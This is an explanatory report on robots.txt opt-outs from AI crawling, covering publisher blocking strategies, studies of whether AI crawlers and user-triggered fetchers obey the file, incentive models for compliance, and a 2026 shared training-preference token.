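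Some defaults don't appear in robots.txt. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other sites, can block crawlers in its own network. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission* puts Cloudflare's share of the web at about 20% and describes a new default that blocks AI crawlers unless site owners allow them. Lawenda describes a milder policy, saying that since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. The robots.txt files Lawenda collected could not show these blocks, so the study may understate how much such companies decide.

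### Can an opt-out still count as consent refused?

Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform sets for its users. A default can protect owners who object to AI training but would never have edited a robots.txt file. It can also opt out a shop whose owner would like AI models to be trained on its product information. Shoptet's customers can change the setting, and about 1% of its shops have a line permitting all uses, but nobody has asked the other owners whether they know about the setting. The law is unsettled on whether a default counts as the rightholder's own decision.

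A missing opt-out is just as hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt, while over 97% wanted some way to keep crawlers off their sites. Among the 38 who knew about the file and had their own website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over the file. Four of the eight hosting services that artists used most didn't let them edit it. An AI company that treats a missing opt-out as permission will therefore count some artists as agreeing when they had no way to opt out.

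Other owners may publish no refusal because they want to appear in AI answers, as Lawenda points out. Liu and colleagues found 79 popular sites that explicitly invited GPTBot, including shops that may have hoped for more visitors. Among sites that publish no refusal, a count of robots.txt files can't separate owners who want to appear from those who would refuse if they could. The prevalence figures therefore measure how many sites publish a refusal, and are weak evidence of how many owners object.

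The form of a default also affects what it can achieve. Shoptet's line doesn't disallow any path. Most Czech opt-outs work this way, so an AI company could ignore them without breaking a Disallow rule.

### How publishers decide whom to refuse

Large publishers are more likely to choose their own rules, and FT Strategies describes several approaches. Publishers that depend on reach often stay open to AI crawlers. FT Strategies considers refusing all AI crawlers better suited to publishers with premium content whose readers can find them without AI. Publishers can also set different rules for different content, leaving routine news open and closing archives or specialist sections, but the number of rules grows quickly.

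Many publishers instead refuse training crawlers but admit AI search crawlers. Of the 70 publishers, 39 completely refused GPTBot but only 16 completely refused OAI-SearchBot. FT Strategies counts 23 that refused GPTBot and left OAI-SearchBot at least some access, and calls this the market's "emerging default". That description may be premature, since 23 is a third of a hand-picked sample. Admitting search crawlers limits what a publisher loses by blocking, but it also gives away current articles for grounding, which FT Strategies expects to become more valuable than training.

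Some publishers disallow their partners' crawlers. The Spanish newspaper El País disallows PerplexityBot, although its owner has a partnership with Perplexity, an AI search company. A publisher can supply articles to a partner through a private feed while disallowing the partner's crawler on its public website.

Publishers that refuse crawlers by name can miss some. Deck (2026) reports in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* that Known Agents, a company that tracks bots, lists more than 2,000 related to AI, and that most English-language news publishers refuse only a fraction of them. Publishers also get names wrong. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of sites refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic said were not its crawlers, but still allowed Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

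An allowlist avoids this problem, because the publisher only has to name the crawlers it wants. Dow Jones switched to one in May 2026 for all its consumer news sites, including The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch. The Journal's list has more than 60 bots, including search engine crawlers and three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing agreement with Dow Jones's parent company, News Corp. Nolly Evans, the chief development officer at Dow Jones, told Deck that the policy signals to outsiders that they "must negotiate and partner directly with us".

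Reuters and Time made the same change that month, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Time allows about 70 bots, some of which keep its website running. Reuters allows a bot if it is covered by a licence, brings readers, helps the site function or supports its advertising. Reuters managers accept that a crawler can ignore the file, but they want blocking to lead to talks about payment. They also use the public list as a benchmark for spotting unauthorised scraping.

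An allowlist takes more care than a blocklist, because forgetting a useful bot can break something. People Inc., a magazine publisher, enforces its allowlist with server-level blocks. The change increased the number of user agents it blocks from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. It also stopped the company's email syndication for about five minutes, because staff had forgotten that the services involved check every link before sending.

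Allowlists, which refuse all bots by default, are still rare. Known Agents found them on about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publisher sites, or around 20 sites. News Corp owns many of these, so even fewer companies have made this decision.

### The sources that remain open

Reputable news sites are much more likely to opt out than sites that spread misinformation. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,179 reputable sites and 493 misinformation sites that had a robots.txt file. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI user agents on average, and the misinformation sites fewer than one. Of the reputable sites, 60.0% completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Differences in popularity did not fully explain the gap.

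Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found much the same, with 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting refusing GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Both studies relied on ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first. Refusal rates also differed by political leaning, at 58.0% for outlets rated neutral, 19.6% for left-leaning outlets and 4.1% for right-leaning ones.

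However, the gap in robots.txt overstates the difference in access, because many misinformation sites block AI crawlers at the server even though they rarely publish a refusal in robots.txt. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's home page as ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites blocked them. When they used the name Anthropic-AI instead, 18.0% of the reputable sites and 10.2% of the misinformation sites did.

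If crawlers obey the published refusals, training data should shift away from careful reporting. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for this shift in FineWeb, an English training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Between the first releases for 2020 and 2025, the share of tokens from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. In relative terms, the share of hyperpartisan text grew by 28.8% on the right and 18.6% on the left. These changes fit the pattern of opt-outs, but the comparison can't show that opt-outs caused them, since publishers' output and Common Crawl's choice of pages may also have changed. The dataset didn't get worse in every way, as the share that an automatic grader rated as educational rose slightly, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

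### Archives and researchers

Some publishers restrict web archives' access to their sites because AI companies could collect the same articles from the archives. By early 2026, The New York Times, The Guardian and USA Today Co. had begun limiting the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves old web pages. By that May, more than 340 US local news sites were doing so, according to a Nieman Lab analysis that Techdirt reported. Five of the country's seven largest local newspaper groups own many of these sites, so a few corporate decisions can keep a large part of local news out of the archive.

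Researchers use Common Crawl as well as AI companies, and more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite it. A site that refuses its crawler, CCBot, to keep text away from AI companies also keeps that text from people studying language, public health or the web itself.

Other sites may refuse archives by accident. Longpre and colleagues found that some sites, faced with a growing list of AI crawlers, had simply used an asterisk group to refuse all crawlers. An allowlist also refuses any archive or university crawler that the publisher forgets to include.

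Blocking archives also makes opt-outs harder to study. Fletcher, Longpre and colleagues, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues all used the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files to work out when sites began opting out. If a site blocks the archive completely, later researchers may be unable to date its opt-out.

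## Do AI crawlers obey the file?

Most of the largest AI companies' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt when researchers tested them. User-triggered fetchers ignore it much more often, and some chatbots use text that no crawler with the company's name collected. Published estimates of disobedience range from a few percent to nearly half, largely because they count different programs and calculate percentages from different totals.

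### What happened on test websites

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites and recorded every request to them from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt file used an asterisk to disallow all crawlers, while the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. The team linked to both sites from its own pages so that crawlers would find them.

Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot, OAI-SearchBot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider, which collects training data for TikTok's owner ByteDance, downloaded the file and then fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without requesting the file. Liu and colleagues could not explain that visit, since they had not asked ChatGPT to make it. Twelve other crawlers on their list, including PerplexityBot, never visited, so the test does not show whether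 they would have obeyed.

User-triggered fetchers normally visit a page only when somebody asks a question, so the team tested them in November 2024 by asking questions. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant requested robots.txt first and didn't fetch pages it disallowed. ChatGPT also offers apps by outside developers, some of which fetch pages with their own programs. Liu and colleagues found 23 such programs among the 5,000 most popular apps. One read the file and obeyed it, twenty never requested it, one usually didn't, and one had a bug that made it request the file incorrectly. A publisher whose robots.txt kept out ChatGPT-User could therefore still find its article in a ChatGPT conversation.

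Meta's documentation listed Meta-ExternalFetcher as the name of the program that fetches pages at users' request, but no program with that name visited during the test. Meta fetched pages for users under two other names, which it seemed to use for collecting training data as well. A publisher following the documentation could not have refused only one of these uses.

These results come from one period and two nearly empty sites. A company loses almost nothing by skipping such sites, so the test is better evidence that the crawlers check the file than that they would obey it when it blocks a large archive.

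### Why a larger study found less compliance

Over 40 days, Kim and colleagues (2025) logged 130 bots that identified themselves on 36 working websites at their own institution, and changed the sites' robots.txt files in controlled experiments. Bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules. Some types of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely requested robots.txt at all. Kim and colleagues concluded that relying on the file to prevent unwanted scraping is risky.

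A bot that never reads the file can still comply with a lenient rule by accident. If a site has 1,000 pages and closes 10 of them to crawlers, a bot that fetches 20 pages at random has about an 82% chance of missing all 10, so it would usually appear to comply. If the site then closes every page, the same bot breaks the rule on its first fetch. Some of the drop in compliance under strict rules could therefore come from bots that never read the file, rather than from bots that read it and ignore it.

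The two studies are compatible because they mostly cover different bots. Seven crawlers from large, well-known organisations can obey the file while many other bots do not. OAI-SearchBot's obedience in the first study is a little harder to reconcile with the finding that AI search crawlers rarely check the file. But that finding covers a whole category, and one compliant crawler does not change it much.

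The tests also differed in when the sites began refusing AI crawlers. Liu and colleagues' sites refused them from the start, so any crawler that read robots.txt on its first visit would find the refusal there. Kim and colleagues changed the rules on sites that were already running. A crawler that reads the file once and keeps its copy for weeks, which the standard advises against, would do well in the first test and badly in the second. Publishers who add an opt-out to an existing site are in the second situation.

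### User-triggered fetchers since 2024

ChatGPT-User obeyed robots.txt when it was tested in 2024. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of the programs that search and fetch pages for AI assistants, later found that OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers did not. Between the two tests, OpenAI withdrew its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow the file. Anthropic still promises that its fetcher will comply, and xAI has not documented whether its fetcher will.

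ChatGPT-User may have started ignoring robots.txt before OpenAI changed its documentation in December 2025. According to TollBit figures in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, ChatGPT-User ignored the file 42% of the time in late 2025. TollBit is a company that monitors bots on publishers' sites.

These fetchers are also a growing part of AI traffic. The number of pages that AI assistants requested through Cloudflare to answer users' questions rose more than 15-fold during 2025, according to *Fetch, Read, Reuse*. By mid-2025, Fastly, another content delivery company, attributed about a fifth of its AI bot traffic to user-triggered fetchers. This growth could raise the share of AI requests that ignore robots.txt even if every training crawler kept obeying it.

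### What TollBit's percentages measure

TollBit has data from many working publishers, which academic researchers usually lack. It also gains commercially if publishers decide that robots.txt is not enough, because it sells AI companies licensed access to publishers' content and offers publishers a paywall for bots.

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of all AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. According to TechRadar, the average had reached about 30% by late 2025. This share can rise even if crawlers don't change their behavior, because the denominator includes requests to sites that refused nobody. If a bot ignores robots.txt and makes the same number of requests to each of ten sites, 10% of its requests are bypasses when one site refuses it and 30% when three do. TollBit also reported a 336%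 increase over a year in sites blocking or redirecting AI bots. Publishers were probably adding robots.txt rules at the same time, in which case the new rules caused part of the rise in bypasses.

Counting requests also gives disobedient bots extra weight. Suppose ten crawlers visit a site closed to all of them. Nine request robots.txt and leave, and the tenth fetches 91 pages. Of the 100 requests, 91 break the rule, even though 90% of the crawlers obeyed it. Liu and colleagues counted crawlers rather than requests, which is one reason they found much higher compliance than TollBit did.

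TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026 again use different denominators. The 15% in PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) is a share of the page-fetching agents that TollBit identified on European sites, not a share of requests, so the drop from 30% to 15% does not mean that bots comply with robots.txt more often.

According to PPC Land, the same data show that ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each fetched forbidden pages from almost half of the European sites that had refused them by name. This figure is more useful because it is a share of the sites that had refused the bot, so more refusals would not automatically raise it. But a bot that fetched one forbidden page from a site counts the same as one that fetched thousands.

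TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. This count makes sense for a publisher who wants to know whether a rule keeps bots out, but it doesn't distinguish companies that break a promise from those that never made one or that openly claim an exception.

Newer fetchers can appear to obey robots.txt because few sites disallow them. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. PPC Land warns that a low count of bypasses may mean that a bot is little known, not that it follows the rules.

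### The dispute over Perplexity

All the figures so far depend on bots identifying themselves correctly. In an August 2025 blog post, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using undeclared user agents and switching between networks when sites refused its declared crawlers. To test this, Cloudflare had registered new domains, refused all crawlers on them, and asked Perplexity about their contents. It said the answers included details from the pages.

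Perplexity rejected the accusation. It argued that its assistant fetches pages because users ask for them, which it does not consider crawling. It also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers in the cloud for other companies' software.

Outsiders have no good way to check the point about BrowserBase, which affects estimates of how much hidden traffic Perplexity generated but matters less for the test on new domains. If nobody else knew about those sites, the details in Perplexity's answers probably came from a fetch made for Perplexity, whoever ran the browser. But Cloudflare's own questions could have triggered those fetches, so the test is good evidence that a user's question could lead to a fetch even when a site had refused it, and weaker evidence that Perplexity was secretly crawling sites on its own initiative.

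Someone can accept Perplexity's argument that robots.txt should not apply to user requests and still think the fetcher should identify itself. If it presents itself as an ordinary browser, the publisher cannot refuse it by name or count its visits.

Cloudflare sells tools for detecting and blocking bots, and publishers that no longer trust robots.txt are likely customers. A month before the accusation, it had presented its new default of blocking AI crawlers as the start of a new business model for the web. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent confirmation, but Cloudflare was not the first to complain. *Putting GenAI on Notice*, a legal paper from April 2025, had already described Perplexity as having been repeatedly caught ignoring robots.txt.

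### What server logs cannot show

A typical server log records the time of each request, the page requested, the network address it came from and the name the program sent. The program's operator chooses that name. If a company's crawler obeys robots.txt under its own name, but the company also fetches pages under the name of a web browser, the log will show an obedient crawler and what look like human readers. Digiday reports that many scrapers are indistinguishable from human visitors.

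Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt?* describes a trade test that gave each of twelve assistants its own private addresses, so that any visit could be traced to one assistant, whatever name the visitor gave. The testers concluded that the usual advice, that reputable AI companies identify their crawlers and obey the file, was mostly wrong.

In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) used chatbots' answers to infer which programs had collected their text. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each visiting program a slightly different version of the text: one might read that a person came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. Two months later, the team asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated details that only one visitor had received, its text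 had probably come from that visitor. The team required at least two matching details to rule out lucky guesses.

The method worked for 18 of the chatbots. Six of them repeated text that the sites had served to programs identified as ordinary browsers. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, seemed to rotate through a long list of browser names. The sites had no robots.txt file at that stage, so these visits broke no rule. But refusing AI crawlers by name, whether in robots.txt or with a server-level block, would not have stopped them.

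Ten of the 18 chatbots returned text that search engines' crawlers had collected. Claude's answers, for example, contained text served to Bravebot, the crawler of the Brave search engine. A site can therefore refuse Anthropic's crawlers, see in its logs that they obeyed, and still have its text appear in Claude's answers. Perplexity's answers drew on text served to PerplexityBot and to Googlebot. The Googlebot visits came from Google's network, so Seiden and colleagues concluded that chatbots were using search results rather than sending crawlers disguised as Googlebot. A publisher could prevent this by refusing the search engine's crawler too, but few can do without the search traffic.

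In the next stage, Seiden and colleagues took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt file refusing all crawlers to the other ten. Over the following two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots kept returning text from both groups. The text from the offline sites must have come from stored copies. The text from the sites that refused crawlers could have come from stored copies too, so its appearance in an answer does not prove that a crawler disobeyed the file.

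Three chatbots showed a more suspicious pattern: IBM's Granite, Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova stopped returning text from the offline sites but still returned text from at least some of the sites that had refused crawlers. They may have fetched those pages again despite the refusal, or their indexes may drop sites that disappear and keep sites that only refuse new visits. Seiden and colleagues warn that such differences are not enough to establish a violation. Only Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped returning text from both groups. The study did not include sites that had refused crawlers from the beginning, which would have shown more directly whether a refusal prevents the first copy.

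Chatbots' answers are also an incomplete record of the pages they open, because an assistant can open a page and then use none of it. *Do Generative AI Assistants Respect robots.txt?* (Lopez-Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) traces web access that doesn't show up in assistants' answers.

Logs can also overstate an AI company's disobedience. Anyone can write a scraper that calls itself GPTBot, and its visits will count against OpenAI unless somebody checks its network address against the list OpenAI publishes. Anthropic published no such list for ClaudeBot when Liu and colleagues ran their tests, so they compared the addresses with those that other website operators had reported. Undeclared crawlers cause the opposite error by hiding a company's disobedience, and nobody knows which error is larger.

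An AI company can also buy text from a third party that scraped it. *Putting GenAI on Notice* calls robots.txt a leaky solution because the file addresses only direct scraping. The publisher's log may show the scraper's visit but will not identify the buyer. If the company instead gets the article from another site that copied it, the publisher's log will not show that visit.

Finally, server logs don't show what happens to a page after the server sends it. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) notes that existing compliance studies have the same gap, since they measure only whether bots fetch pages or have permission to. AI companies say that they do not train directly on pages fetched for search or for a user's question. Liu and colleagues note that a site's owner cannot verify this. They also point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, a page that the assistant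 fetched during a conversation could end up in the training data.

### Compliance is not the share of content withheld

A publisher bargaining with an AI company needs to know how much of its content the company cannot get elsewhere, and the compliance rate of the company's crawler is a poor guide to this. For example, suppose a publisher with 1,000 articles refuses a company's crawler, and the crawler always obeys. The company can still get 400 of the articles from its search supplier and 300 from other websites. If 100 articles are available from both, the company can get 600 in total, so the refusal withholds only 40% of the articles despite 100% compliance.

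In the earlier bargaining model, q was the share of the content's value that a refusal withholds. If all the articles are equally valuable, q is 0.4 here. The price in that example was 55q, so the publisher would get 22. If the publisher wrongly assumed that the crawler's perfect record of obeying the file meant all the content was withheld, it would expect 55.

A poor compliance record can also mislead, by overstating how much content a fetcher has taken. Suppose 100 sites with 1,000 pages each disallow a fetcher, and it takes one page from each of 50 sites. It has ignored the refusal on half of the sites but obtained only 0.05% of all the pages. Those pages probably account for a much larger share of the value, because a user-triggered fetcher takes pages that somebody has just asked about. For a news publisher, those may be the day's most important stories.

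Server-level blocks can stop crawlers that ignore robots.txt, and many large sites prefer them. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues found that 1,433 of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two Anthropic user agents at the server. Only 35 of these also restricted them in robots.txt. But a block stops only the crawlers that the server recognises, and it doesn't protect copies held by search engines or reposted on other sites.

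The table sets out the evidence for each kind of program.

| Type | Evidence on obedience | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta-ExternalAgent obeyed on test sites, but Bytespider did not (Liu and colleagues) | The sites were small and new, and many crawlers never visited |
| AI search crawlers | OAI-SearchBot, Amazonbot and Applebot obeyed (Liu and colleagues), but the category as a whole rarely read the file (Kim and colleagues) | Chatbots also get text from ordinary search engines (Seiden and colleagues) |
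| User-triggered fetchers | ChatGPT's and Meta's obeyed in 2024, but only 1 of 23 third-party programs did (Liu and colleagues). OpenAI's and xAI's did not obey in later tests (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*) | TollBit's figures suggest that disobedience is common, but not how much content fetchers take |
| Undeclared scrapers | Six of 18 chatbots used text served to apparent browsers (Seiden and colleagues), and Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading refusals | Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing which visitors are scrapers |

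## Why would a company obey a rule it can ignore?

GPTBot and ClaudeBot obeyed robots.txt on test websites, although nothing would have stopped them from taking the pages. One explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic will still want access and trust from websites next year. A company that ignores the file gets more text now but may lose both if websites find out. A voluntary rule is self-enforcing when this expected loss is at least as large as the gain, because obeying is then in the company's own interest.

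### When obeying pays

Game theorists call this a repeated game: the same parties deal with each other over many periods and can react to what happened earlier. A simple version has four quantities:

- B is what the company gets each period from good relations with websites, such as access to pages that are still open and the trust of publishers it may want to deal with.
- g is what it gains each period, on top of B, by ignoring robots.txt.
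- π is the probability in each period that websites detect this.
- δ, the discount factor, is what one unit of money next period is worth to the company today. If δ is 0.9, it values 100 next period as much as 90 now.

Suppose that detection ends both B and g for good, starting in the next period. A company that always obeys receives B every period, which is worth B/(1 − δ) in total. Let V be the value of always ignoring the file. The company gets B + g now, and with probability 1 − π it escapes detection and faces the same situation next period:

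```
V = B + g + δ(1 − π)V
V = (B + g) / (1 − δ(1 − π))
```

Obeying pays if B/(1 − δ) is at least V, which simplifies to:

```
g/B ≤ δπ / (1 − δ)
```

The right-hand side is the largest temptation that the risk of detection can outweigh. When δ is 0.9, it equals 9π. With a 10% chance of detection per period, the company obeys as long as ignoring the file would add no more than 0.9 times B. With a 1% chance, the limit is 0.09 times B.

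For example, if B is 100 and g is 50, obeying forever is worth 1,000. With a 10% chance of detection, ignoring the file is worth about 789, so the company obeys. With a 1% chance, ignoring it is worth about 1,376, so the company ignores the file.

The limit is the same for a company that ignores the file only once. It gains g and takes a risk π of losing B in every period from the next one on, a loss worth δB/(1 − δ). This case matters for training because a crawler can copy a whole archive in one visit, and the publisher can't take the copy back. The gain g is then the value of the entire copy. With B at 100 and a 10% chance of detection, the company would gain by copying an archive worth 120 but not one worth 80.

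A company that doubts it will survive has less to lose. At δ = 0.5, the limit equals π, so a 10% chance of detection deters only gains of up to a tenth of B.

### What weakens the threat

Websites can rarely impose a loss as large as the one in the model. If detection ends g but the company loses only a share s of B, the limit shrinks to s times its former value. A single newspaper that blocks a crawler takes away very little of B, so the threat depends on many websites reacting to the same discovery. A website may prefer not to react if the company's products send it readers.

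The model also depends on websites being able to stop the company once they catch it. Robots.txt alone doesn't let them do this, because the company can keep fetching. If g continues after detection and only B ends, the limit becomes δπ/(1 − δ + δπ), which lowers it from 0.9 to 0.47 at a 10% chance of detection. A publisher that can block a crawler at the server therefore gives the company more reason to obey the file.

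False accusations do similar damage, for example when a publisher blames OpenAI for a scraper that falsely identifies itself as GPTBot. Let φ be the chance per period that websites punish a company that has obeyed. The limit is then δ(π − φ)/(1 − δ + δφ). If π is 0.1 and φ is 0.05, the limit falls from 0.9 to 0.31, because obeying no longer reliably protects the company. Such mistakes are easier for publishers to avoid when AI companies publish their crawlers' IP addresses.

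As more websites opt out, the rule can become harder to sustain. A company that obeys gets no access to a website that refuses its crawler completely, so the access counted in B comes only from websites that are still open. Suppose all websites are equally valuable and a share x of them refuse. Obeying gives access to 1 − x of the text, and ignoring the file adds x. The ratio g/B is therefore x/(1 − x), which reaches the limit of 0.9 when 47% of websites refuse. If the chance of detection is 1%, the limit is lower, and the ratio reaches it when about 8% refuse.

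By this measure, the general web is far from the higher threshold, while most large news publishers already refuse at least one AI crawler. A company that cares mainly about news would lose much more by obeying than one that wants a broad sample of the web. Licences could keep B high if publishers sold them only to companies that obeyed.

### Which crawlers have a reason to obey

Ordinary search meets the condition easily. The material that early webmasters closed to crawlers was of little use to searchers, so g was small. Search engines also needed access to nearly everything else. Disobedience was fairly easy to notice, because the crawler identified itself in the server's log and the forbidden text might appear in public search results. Few websites were in a position to punish a major search engine by leaving it, but the engine had so little to gain from disobeying that it needed little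 deterrence.

The incentive to obey is less clear for declared training crawlers, because publishers now block the text that developers want most. A company is still likely to be caught if its crawler uses its own name. It may also gain less from disobeying than the text's full value. In the earlier example, the AI company could get 600 of a publisher's 1,000 articles elsewhere, so ignoring robots.txt would add only the other 400. Those other copies weaken the publisher's bargaining position, but they also give the company less reason to disobey. A good compliance record therefore doesn't show that the company would give up text it could get no other way.

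For each page, a company has more incentive to ignore robots.txt with a user-triggered fetcher than with a training crawler. Skipping an article during training collection loses one document among billions, but skipping it during a user's request may leave that user without an answer. The user might then switch to a competitor whose fetcher ignores the file.

Detection does not solve this unless publishers care enough about the visits to respond to them. ChatGPT-User sends its name with each request, so a publisher can see every visit. But most website owners may accept the argument that a person asked for the page, or may want to appear in the answer. If OpenAI therefore loses only 5% of B over these visits, the limit is 0.45 even when detection is certain.

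Anonymous scrapers have almost no reason to obey. Their operators have no relationship with the website to protect, so B is close to zero and any gain is large by comparison. A well-known company that also scrapes anonymously has something to lose only if somebody connects the visits to it. At a 0.1% chance of detection per period, the limit is 0.009, so even a gain of 1% of B would give the company a reason to ignore the rule.

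### What the companies promise about their crawlers

The companies' crawler documentation differs most on user-triggered fetchers. OpenAI applies robots.txt to GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot but now makes an exception for ChatGPT-User. Perplexity makes a similar exception for user-requested fetches. Anthropic says all its bots obey the file, including the one that fetches pages for Claude's users.

These statements determine what outsiders can treat as a broken promise. If Claude-User fetches a page that robots.txt disallows, and the request comes from a genuine Anthropic network address, Anthropic has contradicted its documentation. A similar visit from ChatGPT-User would not contradict OpenAI's documentation, because OpenAI has made an exception for it. Publishers may object just as much to that visit, but they have a weaker case to put to journalists, business customers or a court. In the model,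 an exception leaves π unchanged and reduces s, the share of B that the company loses when websites notice.

Anthropic may also have less to gain from breaking its promise, because few websites refuse Claude-User by name and researchers have found text in Claude's answers that Brave's search crawler had collected. If many more publishers refused Claude-User, the promise would better test whether the company will accept a loss to keep it.

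A company can also withdraw a promise openly, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT-User in December 2025. The simple model, in which a company either obeys or cheats, leaves out this option. Unlike secret disobedience, changing the documentation gives publishers a chance to respond. It also lets the company start ignoring the file without the risk of being caught in a lie.

### One line for many training crawlers

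On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all announced support for a shared way to refuse AI training. It uses an ordinary robots.txt group with a special name. The example below combines it with two groups of the older kind:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /archive/

User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

"__usage_ai-training" is a "policy token", which stands for a use of the content rather than a crawler. The last group records a preference against AI training on every page except those under /press-kit/, where the preference is in favor.

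The other groups still determine what each crawler may fetch. In this example, Googlebot may fetch everything, but once Google supports the token, Google should not train on pages outside the press kit. GPTBot must also stay out of /archive/. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* confirms that its existing crawler controls will still apply.

Sasson points out that an asterisk group never matches the token. No rule already in a robots.txt file counts as a shared training preference, so even a publisher with a strict allowlist has to add the new group. Otherwise, a search crawler on the list could collect the publisher's pages with no shared preference attached to them.

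The idea comes from *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft that Anthropic engineer Kevin Kelley submitted to the IETF that day. The draft adds no new kind of line and doesn't change the matching rules. According to Rijo, its goals include letting sites set preferences for individual paths and not making them restate their existing rules. A crawler that doesn't recognize the token can skip the group as instructions for some other program, so a site can add the group without disrupting older software.

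The four companies have set different timetables, and the line won't mean quite the same thing to all of them:

| Company | When it plans to honor the line | What the line covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Already building support, but no date given | AI training |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training of foundation models |
| Google | Early 2027 | Gemini training, and grounding in Gemini products |
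| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | AI training, with a separate setting for grounding |

Google's scope is wider because it plans to treat a refusal under the token as a refusal of Google-Extended, which already covers both training and grounding. A publisher that wants to keep its text out of Gemini's training could therefore disappear from Gemini's cited answers too. Phillips (2026) says in *One Signal, Three Decisions* that publishers can avoid this by setting Google-Extended explicitly. But because Google-Extended covers both uses, a publisher that allows it might also permit the training it has just refused. None of this affects Google's search rankings.

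Microsoft lets publishers control AI training and grounding separately. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, lists a setting for each, plus a limited grounding option that lets Microsoft's own AI products use a site's content but excludes the grounding services it provides to others. A publisher could therefore refuse training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite its articles. Refusing grounding may make a site less visible in AI products but won't change its ordinary Bing ranking.

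Reports disagree about when Microsoft will retire NoArchive and NoCache, older page-level instructions that publishers have used to restrict its AI. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives 1 February 2027 for both, while Sasson gives 1 March for NoArchive. Schwartz reports that Microsoft's announced timeline includes both dates. Microsoft will begin honoring the new preferences on 1 February, and publishers that rely on the old instructions have until 1 March to set new ones if they want to keep their restrictions.

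Eligible sites can use temporary grounding controls from 15 December 2026 until 30 September 2027. A publisher that added NoArchive years ago and forgot about it could lose its AI opt-out, even though the change is meant to make refusing easier.

### The unfinished IETF work

The IETF had already been working on a shared signal for almost two years. It chartered its AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group in January 2025, and IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) mentions a report from that June that the work was nearly complete. The work was still unfinished when Kelley submitted his draft.

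Kelley's proposal is an individual draft, which anyone can submit. The IETF has not endorsed it, and it has no formal standing in the standards process. Alissa Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) that people submit more than 1,000 such drafts a year. She thinks the token could still become a de facto standard, because websites will have a reason to adopt whatever the largest companies read.

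The working group has adopted two other drafts, which means that its participants roughly agree on the approach. One defines the uses that a website can allow or refuse. The other, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, specifies how to attach those preferences to content. The "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" line described earlier comes from an October 2025 version of this draft (Illyes and Thomson, 2025), which also let a site send the preference with each page or image, in the header of the server's response.

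Content-Usage lines belong to ordinary robots.txt groups, so a site can give different crawlers different preferences. In one example, Illyes and Thomson let a crawler called ExampleBot collect pages for training while asking all others not to train on most of the site. Kelley's token specifies a use but not a company, so a publisher that licenses its archive to OpenAI and refuses everyone else can't express that with the token alone. The licence would have to override the general refusal. A large publisher with lawyers can manage this, but it makes the token a poor tool for selective deals.

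Kelley's approach has the advantage of speed because many crawlers already in use can read a new group name, as Cooper explains, whereas existing parsers skip an unfamiliar Content-Usage line. However, the token takes its definition of "AI training" from the working group's vocabulary, and participants were still discussing some of the wording in November. They had provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search after more heated discussion, but remained divided over a broader category that has variously covered grounding and inference, the stage at which a trained model produces an answer.

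### What the token offers publishers

The best argument for the token is that it saves publishers work. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, counts at least ten mechanisms for refusing AI training, which sometimes conflict. The token would also cover a participating company's future training crawlers without another edit to robots.txt, and site owners who object to training but will never maintain a long list of crawlers could use it.

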